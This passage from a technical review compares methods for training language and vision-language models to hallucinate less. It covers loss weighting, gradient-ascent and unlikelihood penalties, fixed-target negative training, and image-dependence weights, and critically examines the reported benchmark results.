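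Cha and Lee trained T5-small five times with each method on three datasets. Wizard of Wikipedia (WoW) and FaithDial contain conversations in which each reply should be based on a given passage, and MediQA contains summaries of health web pages. The table gives two automatic measures of faithfulness. Q² generates questions from the output and checks the answers against the source, and SummaC uses an entailment classifier.

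| Training | WoW, Q² | WoW, SummaC | FaithDial, Q² | FaithDial, SummaC | MediQA, Q² | MediQA, SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.652 | 0.294 | 0.783 | 0.176 | 0.791 | 0.515 |
| Control tokens | 0.675 | 0.305 | 0.776 | 0.226 | 0.775 | 0.490 |
| Loss truncation | 0.700 | 0.409 | 0.780 | 0.306 | 0.778 | 0.535 |
| mFACT weights | 0.754 | 0.499 | 0.811 | 0.410 | 0.794 | 0.509 |
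| Log-probability weights | 0.769 | 0.429 | 0.845 | 0.365 | 0.813 | 0.542 |
| Entropy weights | 0.774 | 0.550 | 0.840 | 0.409 | 0.785 | 0.497 |

(Control tokens are labels such as "entailed" that the model sees during training and that the developer then uses to request a faithful reply.)

On the two dialogue datasets, both new weightings beat the ordinary loss by a wide margin and also beat loss truncation. ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 0.286 to 0.311 on WoW with entropy weights. The weights from mFACT, which does use a trained faithfulness classifier, scored slightly lower on Q² and as well or better on SummaC in some cases. On MediQA, with 578 training examples and 45 test examples, most differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

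The dialogue gains may come partly from copying. A reply is probably most predictable to a small pretrained model when it repeats the passage, so these weights would favour replies that copy. Copying also raises Q² and SummaC scores, and Cha and Lee didn't measure abstractiveness or length.

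## Training the model away from unsupported tokens

Lowering the loss weight on an unsupported word only weakens the training signal to produce it, whereas a penalty directly lowers the word's probability. Too strong a penalty can damage the rest of what the model has learned, and the penalty doesn't determine which word should replace the unsupported one.

### Two ways to push a word down

Researchers mostly use two losses for this. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the unwanted token. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the usual loss, so training minimises $\log p$. The unlikelihood loss is $-\log(1-p)$, which is the usual loss applied to the event that the model writes anything else. If $z_y$ is the unwanted token's logit and $z_k$ that of any other token, the gradients are

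$$\text{ascent:}\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = 1-p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = -p_k$$

$$\text{unlikelihood:}\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,p_k$$

A positive gradient lowers a token's score, so both losses lower the unwanted token's score and raise all the others. The second line is the first multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. In the weighted loss, gradient ascent therefore gives the unwanted token a weight of −1, and unlikelihood gives it a weight of $-p/(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the token becomes less likely.

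| Probability of the unwanted token | Downward push, gradient ascent | Downward push, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Ascent pushes hardest on tokens the model would hardly ever write, while unlikelihood pushes hardest on the most likely ones. Lowering a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 improves the unlikelihood loss by only 0.01, because that loss is already close to its minimum of 0. The same reduction improves the ascent loss by 4.6, as much as a reduction from 1 to 0.01.

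Unlikelihood, the gentler loss, can push too weakly on unsupported tokens. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) ran Flan-T5 XL over the summaries that Maynez and colleagues' annotators had marked. The first token of an unsupported passage had an average probability of 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for supported tokens. At a probability of 0.2, unlikelihood would push a quarter as hard as ascent. However, Flan-T5 hadn't written those summaries, and the models that did probably gave the words higher probabilities.

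### Why gradient ascent runs away

The use of gradient ascent to reduce hallucination comes from machine unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) chose gradient ascent because it needs only examples of what the model shouldn't write, without good answers to replace them.

Used alone, training the model away from unsupported tokens tends to destroy it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) found that the model's usefulness quickly fell to zero and that forgetting improved only briefly before getting worse. Each step can move the output by a constant amount, so the damage grows in proportion to the number of steps. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), the loss on text the model was supposed to retain exploded within tens of steps, and the output turned into noise. Both papers attribute the collapse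 to the lack of any stopping point.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show in *Beyond Imitation* which tokens cause the harm. They had ChatGPT revise weak answers by Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, and compared the two versions word by word. Words that the revision added got a loss weight of 1, and unchanged words got 0. They applied gradient ascent at half strength to words that the revision removed or replaced, but only if the model had given those words a loss below 0.6 (a probability above 0.55). The table compares this rule with three others on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%.

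| Removed words that the training penalised | MMLU | Average over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 41.0 | 34.2 |
| those with a probability above 0.55 | 40.8 | 34.9 |
| those with a probability below 0.55 | 30.2 | 29.3 |
| all | 28.1 | 28.1 |

This result matches the gradients. Gradient ascent pushes only weakly on a word with probability 0.9 but with nearly full force on an already unlikely word, and the model lost most of its knowledge score when the unlikely words were penalised. Even the safe version scored only 0.7 points higher than training with no penalty. ChatGPT's revisions addressed many kinds of weakness, including missing detail and poor structure, so the experiment is evidence about the stability of the loss but only weak evidence about faithfulness.

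### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever "Leeds" loses, other tokens gain. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) works out what happens if training lowers only the unwanted token's logit. The ratios between the other tokens stay the same, and a token with probability $p_s$ ends up with

$$p_s' = \frac{p_s}{1-p}$$

once the unwanted token is gone. The paper's worry is that a synonym is often next in line, so the model loses the word and keeps the idea.

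When a summariser is trained away from one invented token, the probability may move to another invention. Suppose the model gives seven cities a probability of 0.10 each and "A" the remaining 0.30. Removing "Leeds" leaves the other six cities with 0.67 in total and "A" with 0.33, so the model guesses a city almost as often as before. The probability collects on "A" only when other training examples penalise York, Hull and the rest. The real gradients also spread the probability less evenly than the formula does, because they raise each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability. The most likely alternative therefore gains more than its proportional share, which helps if it is "A" and hurts if it is another city.

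Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, argue that penalised models start to write badly because neither loss specifies what the model should predict instead. They take the original model's prediction, set the unwanted token's probability to zero and scale up the rest, then train the new model to match the result. If the unwanted token is "Leeds", for example, probabilities of 0.60 for "A", 0.10 for "Leeds" and 0.05 for "York" become 0.67, 0 and 0.06. They prove that this target is closer to the original prediction in KL divergence than any other distribution that excludes the unwanted token.

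The unlikelihood loss is closely related to Zhang and colleagues' method. *CE-U* (2025), an unlearning method, trains the model towards its own current prediction with the unwanted token removed. The gradient of that cross-entropy is exactly the unlikelihood gradient above. So unlikelihood also trains the model towards a rescaled prediction, but its target changes as the model trains, whereas Zhang and colleagues' target comes from the original model and stays fixed. As a result, nothing in the unlikelihood loss brings the model back if it drifts.

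They tested the losses on T5-base, a small model fine-tuned on XSum. An automatic rule marked hallucinations in the model's own summaries, and each loss then penalised the marked tokens while training on the others as usual. Without training on the other tokens, the penalised models wrote nothing but disfluent text after a few steps. The table compares the versions that removed at least three quarters of the hallucinations. BLEU here measures how similar the new summaries are to the original model's, and the last two columns count obvious defects across the test set.

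| Training | Summaries with a hallucination | BLEU with original summaries | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.3% | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.1% | 32.8 | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood | 3.4% | 50.3 | 127 | 324 |
| Fixed target on marked tokens | 3.7% | 49.2 | 99 | 67 |

Ascent increased the number of repeated words 17-fold. Unlikelihood mostly avoided repetition but scattered question marks through the text, apparently because some of the removed probability went to a junk token. The fixed target cut these stray question marks by four fifths at a similar hallucination rate. Since only the loss on the marked tokens differed, this is good evidence for the argument about where probability goes. The hallucination rates are less trustworthy because the same rule chose the tokens to penalise and scored the result. Zhang and colleagues warn that their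 method can make similar bad words more common if they are unmarked.

They repeated the experiment on a version of PaLM 2 with a billion parameters. Fixed targets gave the better trade-off until about half of the hallucinations were removed. Beyond that point, fixed targets removed few more, while the two older losses kept removing hallucinations but introduced many more defects.

### Penalties for unfaithful summaries

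*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, by Huang, Yan and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of the two losses on current summarisers. Four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarised articles from XSum and CNN/Daily Mail and chat conversations from SAMSum, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported phrases. It found at least one in 47,678 of the 111,897 summaries, and the other 64,219 counted as faithful.

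The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, summarized 83% of the conversations unfaithfully, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 30%. Even in the unfaithful summaries, most of the text was usually fine. In the 8B model's unfaithful summaries of conversations, 22.9% of the tokens were marked.

The baseline model was trained on the faithful summaries alone, with the ordinary loss. This is a demanding baseline because its training data already excludes every reference summary that GPT-4o flagged. The other versions were trained on the same faithful summaries, with an added penalty for the marked words in the unfaithful ones. The unmarked words in the unfaithful summaries did not contribute to the loss. The faithful summaries had weight $1-\varepsilon$ and the marked words had weight $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1.

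The third method, task vector negation, works on finished models instead of token losses. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters from $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ to some new values, and the difference is called a task vector. Huang, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned one copy on faithful summaries to get $\tau_{\text{pos}}$ and another on unfaithful ones to get $\tau_{\text{neg}}$. They then added part of the first and subtracted part of the second:

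$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\tau_{\text{pos}} - \varepsilon\,\tau_{\text{neg}}$$

The idea is that a model trained to hallucinate has moved in a direction that one can reverse.

The next table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first number in each cell is G-Eval consistency, GPT-4o's 1-to-5 rating of agreement with the source. The second is AlignScore, which comes from a separate model trained to judge whether one text supports another.

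| Training | SAMSum | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.581 / 0.900 | 4.733 / 0.900 | 4.585 / 0.906 |
| Gradient ascent (ε = 0.01) | 4.641 / 0.918 | 4.737 / 0.901 | 4.632 / 0.909 |
| Unlikelihood (ε = 0.5) | 4.749 / 0.918 | 4.796 / 0.915 | 4.702 / 0.919 |
| Task vector negation (ε = 0.3) | 4.760 / 0.928 | 4.785 / 0.924 | 4.686 / 0.935 |

Unlikelihood beat the baseline on both G-Eval and AlignScore for all four models and all three datasets, the strongest result in the study. Task vector negation did best on some of the larger models but failed on the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, where it lowered the G-Eval score on XSum from 3.875 to 3.741 and the AlignScore from 0.855 to 0.841.

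GPT-4o both labelled the training data and gave the G-Eval scores, so those scores probably overstate how well the penalised models perform, just as detectors did for the masked models. AlignScore is the better check. It also shows an improvement, but on SAMSum gradient ascent and unlikelihood both score 0.918, whereas unlikelihood is clearly ahead on G-Eval.

The settings also made the comparison between those two losses uneven. Ascent improved the summaries only when $\varepsilon$ was about 0.01, and larger values eventually stopped the model from writing coherent text. Unlikelihood still helped at values up to 0.7. If the model gives a marked word a probability of 0.9, ascent at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ lowers the word's logit with a gradient of $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, while unlikelihood at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ lowers it with a gradient of $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. Ascent stayed close to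 the baseline because, at the only $\varepsilon$ where it helped, it hardly penalised the marked words that the model was most likely to write.

In one conversation, Pam asks Robert to pick up birthday balloons from a shop in the city centre, and he tells her to text him the address. The baseline's summary has Robert "providing the address of the store". The summaries from both penalised models correctly have him requesting it. The model made by task vector negation had the highest average on this dataset, but its summary has Pam giving him the address and wanting help with "shopping, cooking, and cleaning", neither of which is in the conversation.

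The study measured only faithfulness, so a model that learned to put less information in its summaries could have scored just as well. The results on its third metric, BARTScore, may be a sign of this. As used here, BARTScore is the probability that a BART model assigns to the source given only the summary. On the 8-billion-parameter model, task vector negation lowered BARTScore on all three datasets, while unlikelihood lowered it on SAMSum but raised it on the two news datasets. Huang, Yan and colleagues set the metric aside because they suspect that training a model to lower probabilities also lowers BARTScore. But the probabilities in BARTScore come from BART, a separate model that this training didn't change. It seems at least as likely that the summaries conveyed less of the source, which would also make the source harder to predict.

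The paper acknowledges that nobody checked GPT-4o's labels by hand. It also doesn't test training on the unfaithful summaries with the marked words masked, which would show how much the penalty adds beyond training on the unmarked text around the errors.

### Penalties for invented objects in captions

*EFUF* (Xing, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a training method for image description built around gradient ascent. It needs no human labels because it uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP compares each object mentioned in a caption with small patches of the picture, and the best match is kept. In 200 hand-labelled captions, at most 1.6% of the objects that scored above 32 were hallucinated, and at most 2.3% of those below 23 were real. The method uses thresholds like these to select clear cases and leaves out the objects in between.

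The loss has three parts. The first applies gradient ascent to any clause that contains an invented object, where a clause is the text between the nearest punctuation marks. The second applies ordinary training to clauses with real objects, and the third applies it to whole captions with a high average score. Because the penalty covers the full clause, training on "The airplane's landing gear is down" when the image shows an aeroplane but no landing gear also penalizes the word "airplane".

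The human-judged rate in the table is the share of responses in which people found a hallucination. GPT-4 scored informativeness. Each cell gives the value before and after training.

| Model | CHAIR_S | Human-judged rate | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4 | 45.9 → 38.9 | 69.0 → 45.0 | 86.7 → 87.5 |
| LLaVA | 52.8 → 41.9 | 42.0 → 24.0 | 93.7 → 93.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 71.1 → 40.5 | 60.0 → 46.0 | 91.1 → 90.0 |
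| ShareGPT4V | 46.8 → 36.9 | 31.0 → 14.0 | 89.6 → 91.1 |

These reductions are large, human judges confirmed them, and informativeness hardly changed. However, the penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. On MiniGPT4, training on the good whole captions without the penalty lowered the human-judged rate from 69 to 58, nearly half of the full method's reduction, though it lowered CHAIR_S by only 1.8 points.

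Those whole captions also help keep the model's text coherent. Without them, MiniGPT4's hallucinations fell even further, to a human-judged rate of 39, but Xing and colleagues found many of its captions fragmented and incoherent. Two of the quality measures did not reflect this. The BLEU score was the best of any version, and GPT-4's informativeness score was 87.2, almost the same as the full method's 87.5. Only the perplexity score, an estimate of fluency from the language model GPT-2, got clearly worse. The steady informativeness scores in the table are therefore weaker evidence of text quality than they appear.

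The effect of a penalty may also wear off with further training. In *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied EFUF to LLaVA, which lowered CHAIR_S from 49.4 to 41.8. It rose back to 48.9 after training on 140 of the original hallucinated examples, and to 48.2 after ordinary fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples from the original training data. Fang and colleagues conclude that EFUF only suppresses hallucinations. In their human ratings, however, most of the improvement survived. The human-judged hallucination rate fell from 42 to 24 under EFUF, then rose only to 29 and 27 in the same two tests.

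Their remedy is to look, at each step, for the small change to the model's parameters that would most strongly bring back the invented objects, and to apply the penalty to the model as it would be after that change. LLaVA's CHAIR_S fell to 34.4, stayed at 34.6 after the same 140 examples, and rose to 37.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. The protection was weaker on mPLUG-Owl, whose score rose from 37.3 to 47.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. When they trained mPLUG-Owl with the stronger penalty for more than one epoch, it went on mentioning fewer invented objects but became much worse at answering whether a given object was in the picture.

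### PRISM step by step

The damage in these experiments comes mainly from penalising words that the model wasn't going to write, or from pushing too hard. Xu and colleagues designed PRISM to avoid both. It uses the unlikelihood loss, which they call a complement loss, under tight restrictions:

1. Split each training answer into separate facts and record which of them rely on an earlier part of the answer or on the user's prompt.
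2. Give each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1. A sentence inherits the highest score among the sentences it directly relies on, so a conclusion drawn from a shaky claim counts as shaky. The support weight $w$ is 1 minus the risk.
3. Consider only tokens that belong to a fact and are already the model's first choice at that position.
4. Imagine multiplying the token's probability by $w$ and sharing out the rest among the alternatives in proportion. Go on only if the token would still be the first choice.
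5. Add $-\log(1-p)$ to the loss for that token, with a weight of $1-w$ multiplied by a general strength $\lambda$, normally 0.1.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.60 and the runner-up has 0.20. At a risk of 0.3, the token would drop to 0.42 and the runner-up would rise to 0.29, so the penalty applies with a weight of 0.3. At a risk of 0.5, the token would drop to 0.30 and the runner-up would overtake it with 0.35, so no penalty applies. At a risk of 1, the token's imagined probability is zero, so the fourth step always rules out the penalty. The penalty therefore never applies to the least supported facts in the training data. Xu and colleagues accept this because penalizing a token so much that it was no longer the most likely would train the model towards another continuation that nobody had checked.

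According to the paper's formula, the ordinary loss also stays on every token, including the risky ones. The two terms then pull against each other. If $c$ is the penalty's total weight relative to the ordinary loss, the sum $-\log p - c\log(1-p)$ is lowest at

$$p = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a weight of 0.3, $c$ is 0.03 and the balance lies at 0.97. (Xu and colleagues average the penalty over fact tokens only, which makes $c$ somewhat larger.) On this reading, PRISM still teaches the model the risky fact and only keeps the fact's probability from reaching 1. But the ablation study describes the full method as masking risky facts too, in which case nothing would counteract the penalty. The paper doesn't reconcile the two descriptions.

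The risk scores also depend on whether a fact is supported by the prompt or by earlier text in the same answer, which is different from faithfulness to a source. The training data consists of 265,568 chat answers written by DeepSeek-V3, most of them presumably without a source document. Of about 3.3 million facts, the pipeline traced some 324,000 to the prompt. A true statement from the model's general knowledge can therefore appear unsupported, and a false one can appear supported if it follows from the previous sentence.

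### What PRISM changed

The separate benchmarks behind PRISM's averages moved in different directions. The table gives the change from ordinary fine-tuning, in points.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM (support in the given context) | +0.50 | +0.30 | +1.64 |
| PopQA (questions with retrieved passages) | +1.00 | +5.93 | +1.57 |
| TriviaQA (questions with retrieved passages) | −0.05 | +2.00 | +1.13 |
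| MMLU (general knowledge) | +0.74 | −0.67 | −2.98 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +1.06 | −2.35 | +1.44 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +2.44 | +2.44 | +6.95 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +2.59 | +16.26 | −2.77 |

Scores on the factual benchmarks improved in eight of nine cases, mostly by a point or two. On Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU fell from 50.70 to 47.72, but the average doesn't show this loss because programming scores rose.

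Qwen3-8B's general average would have fallen if its instruction-following score had not jumped 16 points. That jump probably has little to do with PRISM. Xu and colleagues also tested SEAL, which gives the model a special token for declining to answer, and NOVA, which drops training examples that are unfamiliar to the model. Both scored 61.00 on IFEval, close to PRISM's 61.92, while ordinary fine-tuning scored only 45.66. PRISM had the highest factual average of the four methods on every model, though on Qwen3-4B it led NOVA by only 0.14 points.

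Xu and colleagues then varied the method on Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Factual average | General average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 74.01 | 75.35 | 60.81 |
| PRISM, λ = 0.01 | 73.65 | 74.23 | 53.42 |
| PRISM, λ = 0.1 | 74.49 | 77.06 | 63.40 |
| PRISM, λ = 0.5 | 73.81 | 73.33 | 51.76 |
| PRISM, λ = 1.0 | 74.10 | 73.85 | 54.53 |
| Masking of risky facts, no penalty | 73.84 | 74.99 | 61.74 |
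| Penalty, no masking | 74.33 | 72.97 | 52.31 |

Masking the risky facts without a penalty scored slightly below ordinary fine-tuning on both the factual and general averages. These labels don't measure support in a source document, so the result is only weak evidence against the masks used in summarisation. The penalty without masking gained 0.32 points on the factual average and lost 2.38 on the general one.

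As $\lambda$ grows, the factual averages go down, up, down and up again, and all five lie within 0.84 points of each other. This doesn't fit the trade-off that Xu and colleagues see in the rows for $\lambda$, in which a stronger penalty improves factual accuracy but reduces general ability. The IFEval score changes by 10 points when $\lambda$ rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and by nearly 12 in the other direction at 0.5, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the penalty. The clearest sign of a decline in general ability is the MMLU score, which fell from 76.93 at $\lambda = 0.1$ to 74.86 at 0.5 and 73.12 at 1.0.

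## Weighting tokens by how much they depend on the source

A word that a model takes from its source should become harder to predict when the source is damaged. If a photograph shows a dog, adding noise to the photograph should make the word "dog" less likely in the caption, while a word that the model predicts without relying on the photograph should stay about as likely. Comparing the predictions made with the intact and damaged sources gives every token a score without a trained detector. This score might separate an unpredictable price that is in the source from an unpredictable city that isn't, which the loss alone can't do.

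Most of this work concerns image description, where the source is easy to degrade gradually. Shen and colleagues used the comparison to weight the training loss. Their model invented fewer objects when they trained it less heavily on the words that depend on the image, although the obvious plan is to train harder on those words.

### Comparing a clean image with a noisy one

For each training caption, the model makes its predictions twice, once with the original image and once with a copy covered in random noise. The noise scale runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1,000 (nothing but noise). Shen and colleagues use 900, which leaves only traces of the picture. Both times the model gets the same preceding words from the reference. If $p$ is the probability of the reference's token with the clean image and $p^*$ its probability with the noisy one, the dependence score is

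$$d = \frac{p - p^*}{\max(p,\, p^*)}$$

Dividing by the larger probability keeps the score between −1 and 1. A fall from 0.40 to 0.04 gives 0.90, and so does a fall from 0.0040 to 0.0004, so a rare word can score as high as a common one.

Tokens that score at least 0.25 are "image-positive", because the image makes them more likely. Those that score below −0.25 are "image-negative", because the image makes them less likely, and the rest are "image-invariant".

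When LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a widely used open model, described 500 photographs, most of the tokens it generated did not depend on the image. In the phrase "Nintendo Wii console" from one caption, only the opening "N" and "console" depended on it. The tokens in between follow almost automatically from the "N".

The invariant tokens also included most of the objects, both real and invented. About 95% of the invented objects were within three tokens of an invariant token, and only about half were that close to an image-positive one. Shen and colleagues conclude that the invented objects come mainly from the model's learned language patterns. The 95% figure doesn't support that conclusion, because if 60% of tokens were invariant and scattered at random, more than 99% of all tokens would be within three tokens of another invariant one. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), which develops a dependence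 score for reinforcement learning, makes a more direct comparison by sorting the tokens of generated captions into truthful and hallucinated. It also attributes the hallucinated tokens mainly to learned language patterns.

### From scores to loss weights

Shen and colleagues tried two schemes. To emphasise image-negative tokens, they set $w = -d$ where $d$ is negative and $w = 0$ elsewhere. To emphasise image-positive tokens, they set $w = d$ where $d$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. A softmax then turns these values into loss weights for a caption of $T$ tokens:

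$$\text{weight}_t = T \cdot \frac{e^{\tau w_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{\tau w_j}}$$

The weights average 1. The temperature $\tau$, usually 0.5, controls how much they vary. At $\tau = 0$, every weight is 1, as in ordinary training.

The weight of the token that ends the text never drops below 1, because lowering it too far affected the length of the captions. Reweighting starts only halfway through training, on the theory that the model must learn to use the image before its scores mean much. The second set of predictions adds about 20% overhead to training and none to using the finished model.

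Take an invented example. The photograph shows a dog on a rug, and the reference wrongly reads "Dog on a sofa". With the end-of-text token, that makes five tokens:

| Token | Probability, clean | Probability, noisy | d | Weight, image-negative emphasised | Weight, image-positive emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.40 | 0.04 | +0.90 | 0.95 | 1.38 |
| on | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
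| a | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.50 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| sofa | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| end of text | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.95, raised to 1 | 0.97, raised to 1 |

These weights change the training signal very little. Under the image-negative scheme, the invented "sofa" keeps 95% of its signal, whereas a correct mask would have removed all of it. The effect is small for any caption because $w$ lies between 0 and 1, so the softmax at $\tau = 0.5$ can't give one token more than $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times the weight of another.

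The example assumes that the model can't detect whether the image contains a sofa. If it could detect that there wasn't one, the clean image would make "sofa" less likely than the noisy one, say 0.10 against 0.20. The word would then be image-negative, with $d = -0.50$, and its weight would rise to 1.15. So the scheme can give a wrong word more weight when the image is evidence against it, which is odd for a method meant to reduce hallucination. Shen and colleagues report that image-negative tokens are mostly not objects, which would make this uncommon.

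### What happened to the captions

They fine-tuned four models, one of them on two datasets. Each cell shows CHAIR_S (lower is better), then object recall (higher is better).

| Model and training examples | Ordinary loss | Image-negative emphasised | Image-positive emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, 23,000 | 54.2 / 78.3 | 51.2 / 78.4 | 56.8 / 78.6 |
| LLaVA 7B, 150,000 | 57.0 / 78.7 | 48.8 / 77.6 | 52.2 / 79.3 |
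| LLaVA 13B, 23,000 | 54.6 / 77.3 | 51.0 / 76.6 | 52.4 / 77.8 |
| PaliGemma 3B, 23,000 | 51.0 / 76.3 | 47.8 / 74.4 | 52.8 / 79.1 |
| Bunny 8B, 71,000 | 44.4 / 74.4 | 40.4 / 73.5 | 44.0 / 75.9 |

Emphasising image-negative tokens lowered CHAIR_S in every case, by 3.0 to 8.2 points. Recall rose by 0.1 points in one case and fell by 0.7 to 1.9 points in the others. Average caption length stayed within 1% of the ordinary model's, except on the 150,000 examples, where it fell from 105 to 100.

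Emphasising image-positive tokens raised recall in all five rows. Hallucination, measured by CHAIR_S, rose in two rows and fell in the other three, by as much as 4.8 points, although Shen and colleagues say that this emphasis increases it. On the larger LLaVA dataset, this scheme beat ordinary training on both measures.

Surprisingly, giving more weight to words that depend on the image can make the model invent more objects. This is probably because the score measures whether the image makes a word more probable, not whether the image supports it. A picture of a kitchen makes "sink", "oven" and "knife" all more probable, even if it shows no knife. Training harder on such words makes the model more likely to name anything that fits the scene, so it finds more of the real objects but also invents more.

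The bridge summary has the same problem. Without the article, "Leeds" would be a much less likely opening, because nothing would suggest a story about a council. The word would therefore count as dependent on the source, although the source never mentions Leeds.

### How much of the gain is real

Each of these results comes from a single training run, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the cost of training. All the CHAIR_S scores in the table are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that the test used 500 images. If so, a difference of 3 points is 15 captions.

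Another experiment in the same paper gives an idea of how much the scores vary for other reasons. The team removed some of the 150,000 examples and trained LLaVA 7B on the rest with the ordinary loss. They chose which examples to remove either at random or by total dependence, the sum of $d$ over all tokens in an example.

| Training data | CHAIR_S | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 57.0 | 78.7 |
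| Random 10% removed | 52.8 | 78.6 |
| Random 20% removed | 50.4 | 78.3 |
| 10% with lowest dependence removed | 49.2 | 78.3 |
| 20% with lowest dependence removed | 46.8 | 78.4 |
| 10% with highest dependence removed | 44.4 | 76.9 |
| 20% with highest dependence removed | 48.4 | 75.2 |
| All examples, image-negative tokens emphasised | 48.8 | 77.6 |

Reweighting lowered CHAIR_S by 8.2 points, but discarding a random fifth of the data lowered it by 6.6. Discarding the fifth that depended least on the source did better than reweighting on both measures.

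Random removal shouldn't help this much. Every model went through its data twice, so removing data shortens training, and less training might mean fewer learned hallucinations. Or the run on the full data may have come out unusually badly, so that any second run would have looked like an improvement. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) also removed a random 20% of this dataset, using an older version of LLaVA, and CHAIR_S barely changed (35.4 before, 35.5 after). This makes a bad run the more likely explanation, although the training set-ups differed.

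Tests of other settings gave mixed results. On PaliGemma, raising the temperature through 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 lowered CHAIR_S from the ordinary model's 51.0 to 49.8, 47.8, 46.8 and 44.4. This steady decline is stronger evidence than any single comparison, because four runs would rarely fall in order by chance. Recall was 74.0 at the highest temperature, down from 76.3, and length barely changed. On LLaVA 7B, the same four temperatures gave scores between 51.2 and 52.2 in no particular order. Delaying the start of reweighting had no clear effect either. PaliGemma scored 48.4 with reweighting from the first step, 50.8 when it began a quarter of the way through training and 47.8 when it began halfway. Shen and colleagues chose their default settings from these CHAIR results, which makes the main table look slightly better than it should.

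The method looks stronger on models that are already fine-tuned. The team gave finished LLaVA models one more pass over the 23,000 captions, with a temperature of 1. CHAIR_S was 42.4 for both the 7B and 13B models, against 48.8 and 48.2 with the ordinary loss. Recall was about 1.4 points lower. The gain was 3.6 points on Bunny and only 0.4 on PaliGemma.

The improvement doesn't show up in FaithScore, which isn't limited to objects. Across the five settings in the main table, emphasising image-negative tokens lowered the score slightly in three and raised it in two, never by more than a point. The weights probably remove some invented objects, along with a few real ones, but the 8-point gain on the large dataset is probably mostly luck, and there is little sign that the captions became more accurate in other ways.

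### The opposite choice

Other researchers give more weight to image-dependent words and report good results. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Image*, compare each token's logit with and without the image. They limit the difference to between 1 and 5, average it over neighbouring tokens, and use the result as the weight, scaled so that the weights in a caption sum to 1. Before the averaging, a strongly image-dependent word counts five times as much as one that the image doesn't affect, a far wider spread than in the scheme above.

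They also treat words that contradict the image in the opposite way, giving them the lowest weight because their difference is low or negative. This matters because contradictions are common in the usual training data. Three annotators looked at 100 samples from each of two popular caption collections, including the source of the 23,000 captions above, and found a contradiction in about half.

With these weights, LLaVA-NeXT-13B improved from 78.4 to 80.1 on questions about scanned documents and from 63.8 to 67.2 on questions about charts. On TextCaps, where captions must include text visible in the picture, its similarity to human captions (CIDEr) rose from 118.2 to 124.4. Xiao and colleagues also randomly swapped the images in up to 30% of the training pairs, and the weighted model lost less accuracy than the ordinary one.

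None of this measures invented objects in long descriptions. The nearest test is POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Across nine models, POPE scores changed by −0.7 to +1.8 points, with no clear trend. The image-positive column in the table above can also be read as showing more detail with roughly the same amount of hallucination, so the two papers' data are closer than their recommendations.

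The gains may not carry over to other models. In *Decoupled Proxy Alignment*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method by training with nine combinations of three newer language models and three caption collections. The average over eight benchmarks rose in five combinations and fell in four. Their own version, which uses the difference in probability instead of the difference in logits, improved on ordinary training in all nine, by 0.3 to 2.9 points. But it also adds a preliminary step, in which they train a copy of the language model on the caption text alone. They then freeze this copy while training a connecting layer to pass on information from the image, so that the layer isn't also trained to match the captions' style. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of this step from that of the weights.

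Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, go furthest, training only on the examples and tokens that the image makes much easier to predict. They report better use of the image and less reliance on language patterns, with far less training text. Shen and colleagues, however, found that removing the examples that depended most on the image made the model invent fewer objects. Both findings can be right, because a model may get better at interpreting an image and still name too many things when asked for a long description.

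### Letting the model stop

Yue and colleagues attribute many invented objects to captions that are too long. The reference captions in the LLaVA data include details too small for the model to detect. Once the model has described everything it can detect, it may assign a high probability to stopping, but the reference continues, so ordinary training lowers that probability.

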